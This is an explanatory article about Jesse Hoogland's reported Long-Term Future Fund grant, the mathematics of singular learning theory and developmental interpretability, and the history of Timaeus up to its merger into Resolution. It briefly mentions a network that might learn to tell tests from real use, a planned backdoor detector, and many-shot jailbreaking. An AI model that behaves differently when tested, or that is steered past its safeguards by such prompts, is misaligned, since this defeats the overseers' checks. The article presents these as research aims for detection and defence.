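# Jesse Hoogland's 2023 Long-Term Future Fund grant and the founding of Timaeus

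## The grant and what the public record shows

Jesse Hoogland is an AI safety researcher who, with colleagues, announced the research organisation Timaeus in 2023. Around the same time, he reportedly received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants to people and projects working on catastrophic risks, especially those from artificial intelligence. The grant was reportedly meant to support applying singular learning theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and building a new research programme called developmental interpretability.

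Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Developmental interpretability uses tools from SLT to study how structure forms inside a network during training. Its supporters hope to detect when a network changes so that they can predict dangerous capabilities and intervene early, according to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, which lists Hoogland as a contact for the field. Hoogland also applied publicly for funding for this programme on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Timaeus says it began planning in June 2023, and Hoogland (2024), in *Timaeus's First Four Months*, dates the announcement to late October of that year.

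The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF* explains that the LTFF closed because its managers decided to step back and judged that donors had trusted them in particular with the money. A successor with much the same scope, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*.

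Two LTFF payout reports cover 2023. Neither names Hoogland, and neither gives an amount, a date or a reason for a grant to him.

### What the payout reports can show

How much the absence of a grant to Hoogland means depends on the report. The earlier one, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers January 2022 to April 2023 and is close to a full list. It gives the recipient, purpose, amount and month of decision for nearly every grant. A grant to Hoogland in that period would normally be listed under his name, so the lack of an entry is some evidence that the fund made no such grant then.

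It does not count for much, because the list is far from complete. Fifty-two grantees, who together received $1.41 million, asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Many others appear only as "Anonymous", including 17 of the recipients in the first four months of 2023. None of the anonymous rows mentions SLT, but some are vague enough to fit many people in the field. One from April 2023, for example, records $18,000 for independent projects and "upskilling for AI safety work". Nothing connects that row, or any other, with Hoogland.

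The table also lists some grants under another person's name. The fund's $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, is under Victor Warlop, and a retreat that the longer notes describe as a grant to the Alignment Research Center is under Kyle Scott. Some amounts also differ between the notes and the table. The grant for the retreat is $54,543 in the notes and $72,000 in the table, and the one for Solomon Sia's work on prediction market regulation is $71,000 in the notes and $138,000 in the table. So even an amount listed under Hoogland's name might not be the sum he received.

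The later report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes only six of 141 grants and refers readers to the fund's public grants database for the rest. It covers the months in which Hoogland and his colleagues were planning and launching Timaeus. Hoogland is not among the six, but Zhang warns that they are probably unrepresentative, and his absence is almost no evidence about whether he received a grant in this period. The database is more likely to have an entry for him, if he allowed one. Thirteen grantees from this period asked for no public report, and another 25 asked the fund to withhold their names.

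| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Acceptance rate, counting desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, leaving them out | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grantees who asked for no public report | 52 ($1.41 million) | 13 ($0.53 million) |
| Source | Bergal and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |

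Grantees had this choice because EA Funds made public payout reports optional in 2021, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues told donors in *July 2021*. The option was meant for people with sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, for work on dangerous information. By 2024 Zhang liked the option slightly less, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity simply because a public funding source can be a nuisance. At least one other manager disagreed. Readers can therefore infer little about a person or project from a missing name.

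A published rationale would have been even rarer. Of the 327 grants in the earlier period, Bergal and colleagues explain only 15 at any length. The other grants listed in the report get a single line each. The lack of a written case for funding Hoogland is therefore typical of LTFF grants and does not suggest reluctance or secrecy.

### How the fund made its decisions

The fund described its general procedure, though neither report connects it with Hoogland. One manager took charge of each application as its primary investigator. Other managers might then look at it, and contested cases went to a vote. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for the AI safety community. The primary investigator strongly supported the grant, and it passed even though two managers who had examined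 it in detail doubted that it met the fund's standard for funding and some worried that the group was taking on too many projects.

That outcome fitted the fund's policy of leaning towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more or less neutral. The policy draws on what grantmakers call hits-based giving, which holds that if most of the value lies in a few outstanding successes, one person's enthusiasm is a better guide to them than a committee's mild approval. This favours unusual research, as long as one manager strongly supports it. It also makes an LTFF grant weaker evidence that the managers agreed than an outsider might suppose.

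A fund manager could champion a grant without believing in the research direction. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, recommended $220,000 for a year of work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, despite disagreeing "pretty strongly" with Turner's direction. Habryka still thought the grants to Turner were among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner had produced more insight from that direction than Habryka had expected. In a similar decision about a team that wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, considered two questions: whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. He rated the team only moderately on the first question, and his favorable view on the second owed much to strong references.

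The closest parallel to funding SLT is probably the $100,000 that the fund awarded Vanessa Kosoy in April 2023 for the learning-theoretic agenda, another attempt to give alignment a mathematical foundation. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with the core of the work and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly. Habryka based the recommendation on positive references and the quality of Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, and expected the work to help mainly indirectly, by exposing confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence operates. The grant shows that the fund was willing to support difficult mathematics that its evaluator could not follow in detail, though it isn't evidence of how anyone there judged Hoogland.

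Once a manager wanted to fund someone, they had to decide how much to give. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, described the common method in an appendix to a piece by Bergal and colleagues. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work, and compared roughly 70% of that figure with the request. If the two were close, the applicant got what they had asked for. If not, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount. For example, if a researcher could earn $150,000 a year at a company, the rule would give $105,000 for a year, or $52,500 for six months.

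Parikh defended these sums by saying that many grantees could easily find jobs in large technology companies or finance, that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security. Habryka saw the 30% discount as a compromise between lower pay, which would lose good people to industry, and higher pay, which would attract applicants who liked the prospect of money with little supervision. But Habryka also thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees to cover their extra costs, which would cancel much of the discount. Habryka was also unsure whether the whole policy should survive the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to such causes.

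### The funding bar in 2023

Money was getting scarcer throughout the period in which the grant is supposed to have been made. Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022, the fund raised the minimum rating a proposal needed because less money was available for work on the long-term future in general. Based on the managers' ratings, the new minimum would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

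The fund's finances then got worse, and on 3 July 2023 it held $992,870.53 in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the higher bar for funding. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, offered to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The managers raised the bar several more times, and it peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, donations had brought it back to roughly its level at the start of 2023.

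The missing date matters because an award to Hoogland in January 2023 would have faced noticeably weaker competition than one in September, when the fund was rejecting proposals it would have paid for a few months before. The acceptance rate also fell by about half between the two reports, which is consistent with this, though a change in the quality of applications could account for some of the drop. "Around 2023" could refer to either approval or payment, which could be months apart. The fund had approved Turner's $220,000 in April, for instance, but had still not paid it when the report came out.

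### The fund's other support for singular learning theory

Only one grant in the two payout reports mentions SLT. In February 2023 the fund awarded Liam Carroll $8,000, a six-week stipend to write expository blog posts bringing the theory together for computer scientists, with no new research promised. At least one fund manager had therefore come across SLT in connection with AI safety by then, and thought it worth explaining to a wider audience, about four months before the planning of Timaeus began.

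The grant descriptions are short, so a search of the table for SLT may miss other grants that funded work on it. For example, Garrett Baker received $96,000 in October 2022 for twelve months of "alignment research", and the entry doesn't mention a theory or method. The search would miss this grant regardless of what he went on to study. It would also miss a grant to Hoogland with a similarly general description, though a reader could recognize his name.

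These two awards also don't help much in guessing what Hoogland received. Carroll's stipend works out at about $69,000 a year and Baker's at $96,000, but the fund's other stipends varied far more. Between January and April 2023, its six-month stipends for individual researchers ranged from $6,000, for Iván Godoy to study alignment full-time and start a research group in Buenos Aires, to $69,940, for Alexander Lintz to work on AI governance and strategy. Location, experience and the size of the original request all affected the amount, and neither report says how much Hoogland requested.

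## The theory and research programme behind the grant

In a neural network, many different parameter settings compute the same function. SLT is built around this feature, which classical statistics handles poorly. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data.

Some of this freedom is always present because of the network's design. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so doubling everything that feeds into it and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an early post on the theory, Hoogland was more interested in freedom that exists only at particular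 settings. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Training can create or remove this kind of freedom, so a network with a fixed number of parameters can act like a smaller or larger one at different times.

Statisticians call a model regular if every setting gives a different probability distribution and every small change to the parameters makes a detectable difference. All other models are singular, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) classes neural networks of virtually any architecture as singular. In a regular model with d parameters, d/2 is a sensible measure of complexity. In a singular model this is usually too high, because some of the parameters are redundant.

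### Complexity as volume

SLT instead measures the volume of settings around a local minimum of the loss whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, and finding an almost equally good setting takes less information. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) express this information in bits in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, where halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits.

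Two models with two parameters each, a and b, show why counting parameters isn't enough. Suppose the first multiplies one input by a and another by b, then adds the results. If the right answer is always zero, its loss (with suitably scaled inputs) is a² + b². Only a = b = 0 is perfect, and the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters, as in any regular model.

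The second model multiplies a single input by a and then multiplies the result by b, like two neurons in a chain. If the right answer is again zero, the loss is a²b². Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect, and these settings form a cross. Within the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is one half, so λ = 1/2. The logarithm comes from the point where the arms of the cross meet. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc loses 99% of its area, while the area around the cross falls by about 83%, from 1.32 to 0.22.

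The more familiar method of judging a minimum's breadth by its curvature, using the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), also fails here. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) compare the losses a⁴ + b⁴ and a²b⁴. At the origin both Hessians are all zeros, yet λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second.

### Why a learner can switch solutions suddenly

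Watanabe's main results are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over all the settings, and as examples arrive it shifts probability towards the settings that explain them best. The new distribution is the posterior. The free energy of a region of parameter space, F, is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight in the posterior, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to one. A region with low free energy therefore has high posterior probability. Watanabe's approximation is

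F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data.

Both terms follow from the volume argument. A setting whose loss exceeds L by ε has its weight multiplied by e^(−nε), so settings more than about 1/n above the minimum hardly count. The rest fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying that volume by that weight and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n. In a regular model, where λ = d/2, this is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

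*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) explains how the same formula can compare regions inside a single network. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.20 and λ = 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.19 and λ = 10. B fits the data slightly better but is much more complex. Its advantage in fit is 0.01n and its penalty for complexity is 8 log n, and the two are equal at about n = 7,100.

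| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,217.4 | 1,227.0 | About 15,000 to 1 for A |
| 7,100 | 1,437.7 | 1,437.7 | About even |
| 8,000 | 1,618.0 | 1,609.9 | About 3,300 to 1 for B |

Between 6,000 and 8,000 examples, nearly all the probability moves from one solution to the other, though neither solution changes. This is a phase transition in SLT's sense. The timing is sensitive to the numbers. If the losses differed by only 0.001, the switch would happen at about 91,000 examples. The approximation also leaves out smaller terms, including how much probability the prior gave each region. If those terms favoured A by 5, the switch would happen at about 7,700 examples.

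### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) with a method that Lau and colleagues developed. It starts from the trained network and changes the parameters in many small steps, using a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a random kick, and a pull back towards the starting point, and takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. The push is weaker than in an ordinary Bayesian posterior by a factor of log n, which lets the sampler explore more widely.

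The rise in loss is the average loss over the sampled settings minus the loss at the starting point, and the estimate is this rise multiplied by n/log n. With a million training examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. If the network's settings can change in many directions without raising the loss much, the estimate is low.

The estimated learning coefficient depends on how the sampling is done, although the true coefficient doesn't. If the steps are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate can be far too high, or the calculation can fail. If they are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. A weak pull lets the sampler move into a neighbouring region with lower loss, which can produce a negative estimate even though a true learning coefficient can't be negative. A strong pull outweighs the effect of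 the loss. Lau and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that replacing a sharply bounded neighbourhood with a gentle pull gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions.

Lau and colleagues' best evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks and have known learning coefficients. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image classifier the true value was unknown, so they relied on comparisons between networks that differed in one respect, such as the learning rate. Hoogland and van Wingerden likewise cared more about whether the estimates ranked networks correctly than about their exact values.

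The LLC is also difficult to apply during training, because its definition assumes a local minimum and a half-trained network often isn't at one. The risk of negative estimates is particularly high there. Hoogland and van Wingerden's position in the discussion under their post was that the estimates often look sensible anyway, but that the theory didn't yet account for this.

### The 2023 agenda

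In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and two colleagues published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda centred on these sudden switches. They proposed to find the transitions in a network's training, locate the weights involved in each, and work out what had formed. They hoped that enough of a network's structure appears during transitions that a record of them would explain much of the finished network.

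Most work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, starts from the finished network. Researchers look for features, the properties of an input that a network represents, and for circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a task. The developmental approach instead compares checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. It draws a deliberate comparison with embryology, which explains an organism by following how it develops. A change that involves only a small part of the network should be easier to understand than the whole finished network.

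Suppose the LLC jumps between two checkpoints while the loss hardly moves, which could happen if a new circuit matters for only one of the thousands of tasks that contribute to the average loss. Researchers would sort the weights into those that changed, those that controlled the change and those that were irrelevant, then apply mechanistic interpretability to the relevant part. They might find that the network had begun to distinguish tests from real use, and could then examine that ability more closely or change or stop the training. Someone studying only the finished network might find the same mechanism, but only after it had formed, and would have to search the whole network for it.

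John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the agenda undersold its safety argument. People can extrapolate a network's behaviour when it changes gradually, but not when it changes suddenly. It is less clear whether the method could give advance warning of a sudden change. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who co-wrote the agenda, said that in early work on a toy model the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition before the loss did. He didn't know whether that would be early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

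The agenda also listed ways it could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of what a network learns, or occur so often that nobody could pick out the important ones. A single transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would again have to interpret everything at once. They might also understand each transition separately but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole network. The application on Manifund added the risk that successful research could inadvertently speed up AI capabilities, and the plan included a confidential assessment of this risk.

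Vanessa Kosoy, whose own mathematical agenda the LTFF had funded, later called this research programme one of the most interesting in alignment but doubted that it should centre on transitions. Kosoy thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation, meaning how networks perform on examples they haven't seen, was important enough to come first. An alignment method has to keep working in new situations, whether or not the network learned the relevant behaviour suddenly.

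### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

In the worked example, a Bayesian learner switches from A to B as it receives more data. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which holds one parameter setting at a time and adjusts it step by step, often on a fixed dataset. The posterior can move to B as soon as B has the lower free energy, however far apart the two solutions are, but gradient descent has to find a path there and may get stuck. We therefore can't infer directly from the 7,100-example figure at which training step a network would switch, or whether it would switch at all.

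The main theoretical objection to the programme, which its founders raised themselves, is that SLT describes transitions in Bayesian inference, whereas neural networks are trained by gradient descent. Hoogland had called the relation between the two his "overall biggest source of doubt" about SLT. The 2023 agenda described the two kinds of transition as "a priori different", but conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in SLT's sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both processes. Chen and colleagues called a version of this conjecture, in which each transition in training has a Bayesian transition behind it, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis".

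In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argued that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low learning coefficient means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent, but nothing in the theory guarantees that such a function is simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse argued that networks generalise because far more of their parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. He also objected that many of SLT's results concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. He didn't think the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling mattered much, since in his view experiments showed the two to be quite similar.

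Skalse is right on the first point, and Lau and colleagues give an example in their reply to him. Their model has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1. It gives weight w⁸ to a simple function and weight 1 − w⁸ to a random lookup table. The table has a lower learning coefficient (1/16) than the simple function (1/2), so the model is biased towards the table. Lau and colleagues think the example is contrived and suspect that in real networks a low coefficient may go with simplicity more generally, but they leave that for future work.

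Murfet replied to Skalse that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, but he agreed that it had not explained why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse said this was exactly his criticism, and Murfet accepted that some popular accounts of SLT had given readers the wrong impression. Both thought SLT might help to explain phase transitions, which the 2023 agenda depended on. The criticism therefore weakens the case for SLT as a theory of generalisation more than it weakens the case for developmental interpretability.

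Murfet and Skalse disagreed about gradient descent, where Murfet thought the gap was probably bigger. Another participant pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution is available. That is hard to explain if training simply samples from the posterior.

Murfet regarded the question of infinite data as a matter for experiment. He said the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well with small datasets in a toy model, but left open whether it would do so for large language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in a network with very many parameters, the approximation's error on a finite dataset could be enormous.

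Later work has partly closed the gap between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which gradient descent approximates sampling from a modified Bayesian posterior. The steps must be small, each batch must be a tiny part of the dataset, and the noise from choosing batches at random must vary slowly across parameter space and be about equally strong in every direction. These are substantial assumptions about a real training run. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory agrees with networks trained by Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, but only after the researchers filter out runs that got stuck at poor minima. A Bayesian learner at equilibrium can't get stuck like that, so the filtering removes the cases where the two processes differ most.

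Many researchers now use the theory without claiming that training itself is Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, treats the neighbourhood of a network's current parameters as its own small Bayesian model and uses that model to study the network. Researchers can measure each checkpoint this way, but they still need a separate argument to explain why training moved from one to the next.

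*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) makes the most direct mathematical progress. It studies an idealised form of gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. The analysis suggests that once this process reaches a set of equally good solutions, it drifts along the set towards the more singular ones. For the loss a²b², for example, a process that starts on one arm of the cross of solutions, away from the centre, is in a valley whose walls become less steep towards the centre. Noise and slope together push it towards the centre, and in the limit it reaches the centre and stays there.

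Larsson derived this limiting behaviour without proving that the process converges to it. The method also needs a smoother loss than ReLU networks have, and the noise in real training isn't equal in every direction. A more basic limitation for developmental interpretability is that the drift is towards simpler solutions with the same loss, whereas the switch from A to B trades simplicity for a lower loss. Larsson leaves open whether a similar theory could describe training before it reaches a minimum, which is when most of the transitions in the 2023 agenda would occur.

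## From independent research to Timaeus

Daniel Murfet, whose plan became the basis of the research, at first thought SLT had nothing to offer alignment. He had trained as an algebraic geometer and turned to deep learning after seeing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on how networks improve with scale. He told Filan (2024), in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP, that his first reaction to Watanabe's book was that geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, and he put it away. When he came back to it, the field was still little more than Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask whether the theory could contribute anything to alignment. Murfet never got to the first email, and when he did reply, he said it could not.

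Murfet changed his mind as he read more about alignment and came to expect AI to keep improving. He had thought of his mathematics as a small contribution, made perhaps decades before anyone else would have made it. That was a weaker reason to do mathematics if machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents. He began sketching the ideas that became developmental interpretability. His "SLT for Alignment Plan" came out of metauni, an online learning community he had founded, according to the Manifund application. Murfet described his ideas as still preliminary in mid-2023, and said that Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of his own students developed them further. Hoogland told Filan (2024), in episode *38.2*, that Murfet was the one who "really put forth this agenda".

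Hoogland came to the theory from physics. He finished a master's degree in 2021, spent a year on a health technology start-up, and then joined the third cohort of the mentoring programme SERI MATS, now called MATS. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he called MATS the turning point after which he worked on AI safety full-time. The LTFF's grant to MATS was for the programme and was not a personal grant to Hoogland. One of his future co-founders introduced him to SLT, which appealed to him because it uses the same mathematics and notation as statistical physics.

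He and Gietelink Oldenziel then explained SLT in a series of posts on LessWrong, the main online forum for discussing AI safety. The team wrote in its Manifund application that the alignment community first learned of the theory's potential value from these posts. The theory took a while to catch on. Filan remembered meeting Hoogland at an effective altruism conference, hearing about "this weird math theory" and politely wishing him well. Filan said that at some point in 2023, it seemed to be all anyone was talking about.

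### The summit and the launch

Much of that attention came from a two-week summit on SLT and alignment in June 2023. The organisers' announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, scheduled the first week online from 19 to 23 June and the second in person in Berkeley, California, from 24 June to 2 July. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) gave 1 July as the last day. The first week was an introduction for anyone with roughly an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. The second applied the theory to a small network that researchers use to study how networks store many features in few neurons. The organisers also planned a weekend hackathon to build new tools.

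About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, and the organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Filan watched from home. The team described the developmental interpretability agenda as the culmination of the summit, and Hoogland and his co-authors posted the agenda on LessWrong on 12 July. The founders had started planning Timaeus in June, before they published the agenda it would work on. On 25 August they invited applications for a developmental interpretability conference, on 30 August they advertised for research assistants, and on 22 October they announced Timaeus.

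No source dates the LTFF grant, so its place in this sequence is uncertain. Its reported purpose is weak evidence for a date in mid-2023 or later, since an application written in January would probably not have mentioned developmental interpretability when Murfet's ideas were still preliminary six months later. But this inference depends on the reported purpose being close to the original grant's wording. Someone summarising an earlier grant for work on SLT could easily have added the newer name.

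Funding the work in 2023 was a considerable risk. Murfet later said that using SLT to study how networks develop had been "quite a speculative proposal" at that point, mainly because of the gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. He thought a year of experiments had made it much less speculative.

### The first Manifund grant

The funding Timaeus publicly acknowledged at its launch came through Manifund. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden had applied there for a six-month project to test whether developmental interpretability was viable. They planned to finish studying transitions in the small network from the summit, then do the same for induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen. After that, they would look for transitions in a range of networks whose circuits researchers already knew, and check whether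 what formed at each transition matched those circuits. They promised to produce papers.

The application was a little inconsistent about the purpose of the six months. In one place the team expected to gather enough evidence "to confirm" that the programme was viable, and in another they expected only a clear idea of whether it was. The second describes a test better because it allows for a negative result.

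In its October announcement, Timaeus put the grant at $142,000 and named Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the main funders. Ashgro, an existing organisation, was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered the money for the project. The grant appears elsewhere as $144,650. The two figures differ by less than 2% and almost certainly refer to the same grant. A small donation after the announcement could explain the difference, since Manifund allows several people to fund one project, but that is a guess.

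The application and the announcement provide only limited evidence about the supposed LTFF grant. In the application, the team wrote that they had not yet secured any other funding for the project. They had sent similar but broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and mentioned no request to the LTFF. The LTFF had therefore probably not already agreed to pay for the same six months of work. But an earlier stipend for Hoogland to study or write about SLT wouldn't have counted as funding for a new project by four people. The LTFF could also have made an award after the team applied.

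The announcement names only the Manifund grant as Timaeus's funding. This is evidence that the LTFF had not funded the organisation by 22 October, but much weaker evidence that it had not funded Hoogland himself, because new organisations don't usually list every stipend their founders have received.

Hubinger links Timaeus to the LTFF only indirectly. As an LTFF manager in 2021, he wrote up six of the grants that Bergal and colleagues reported that July. Two years later he helped fund Timaeus through Manifund and became one of its two advisers, along with David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Hoogland also named Hubinger's writing among his main influences when he entered the field, which he estimated then had only a few hundred researchers. Hubinger's support shows that someone with experience of judging LTFF applications thought the work deserved money, but it doesn't show what the LTFF's managers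 decided in 2023. Someone who knew of his work for the LTFF may later have attributed the Manifund money to the wrong fund.

Hoogland's 2024 interview with Filan could also confuse readers. It ends by thanking the LTFF for financial support, but that support was for the podcast.

### Growth after 2023

Timaeus started small, with remote staff and a few newly hired research assistants. At the launch, its founders said they could use another $500,000 immediately and would try to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as they hoped.

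In a second Manifund appeal in 2024, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to carry out four projects and received $80,680, or 12% of the total, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). The two Manifund grants together came to about $223,000. The staff never tried to complete all four projects, partly because of the shortfall and partly because their priorities changed. They didn't build a planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. They also dropped a study of many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safeguards by filling its prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The other two projects contributed to later papers.

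Larger funders kept Timaeus running. Timaeus named SFF, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) among them. This mix was fairly typical. Hoogland told Hsu that Coefficient Giving and SFF had supplied most AI safety funding, and that government grants were a more recent addition. Timaeus's list of later funders, which wasn't meant to be complete, doesn't include the LTFF.

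In late 2024 Murfet and his students in Melbourne were concentrating on the theory, while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to apply the tools to larger models. According to MATS, where he and Hoogland were both mentors, Murfet left his tenured post in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. His move may be why accounts of who founded the organisation vary. Labenz, in *Embryology of AI*, introduced Hoogland and Murfet as its founders, whereas Hsu called Hoogland "the founder". Hoogland's title was co-founder and executive director. By early 2026 Timaeus had between 10 and 20 people.

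### The merger into Resolution

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on 15 June that researchers from Timaeus and from AISI's alignment team had formed a nonprofit called Sequent that month. AISI was one of Timaeus's funders. Two weeks after the launch, the founders discovered that a friend had started a company with the same name about a month before them, and changed theirs to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist, explained that the new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique. Timaeus reported in August that it had "now merged" into Resolution but gave no exact date, so the merger may have taken effect at the June launch or in the two months after it.

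Resolution wants to provide stronger reasons to believe a superintelligent system would be safe before anyone trains one. Its founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, with methods that work but give little idea of when they will fail. They plan to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once, use AI to speed up the research, and grow to 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They say that every one of these lines could fail, and that automated research may not arrive in time.

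SLT is now one part of a larger programme. The founders expect it to show when intervening in training would most influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. For that they look to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. This is AISI's side of the partnership. SLT might fill a gap in it, because an oversight method could be safe in theory but useless if ordinary training never reaches the safe outcome. Resolution has since added researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, they explain that they joined partly to use AI to speed up their work, although they doubt the work will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

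The founders also had practical reasons for building one large organisation. They thought it would be easier to raise money for than several small ones, and better able to afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their most advanced models. Their prediction about fundraising soon proved right. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders reported that the grant had taken six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the research's computing needs. The base is about 760 times the $142,000 that Timaeus started with, though it supports a much larger organisation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

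Hoogland is on Resolution's founding team, along with Murfet and van Wingerden. The launch post doesn't include his title or duties. According to the post, the directors of Resolution's research areas report to Irving, so Hoogland isn't in overall charge of the research.

The merger also meant giving up research training, one of Timaeus's original aims. In 2023 its founders had described research and research training as their main focus, because the field had too few senior researchers and too little mentoring. Resolution plans to hire people with research experience and has no current plans to take on those who need substantial mentorship. Its founders concede that this could leave fewer opportunities for newcomers, particularly if Resolution also recruits experienced researchers who might otherwise have started their own organisations. They intend to use a small part of the Coefficient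 Giving grant to fund alignment research elsewhere.

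## What the research has found

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, nobody knew how common phase transitions were in neural network training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work. Timaeus called this uncertainty the strongest critique of developmental interpretability it knew of. Its founders thought the programme would be a good investment if many of a network's important structures, such as circuits, form in phase transitions, and they made finding out whether they do a top priority.

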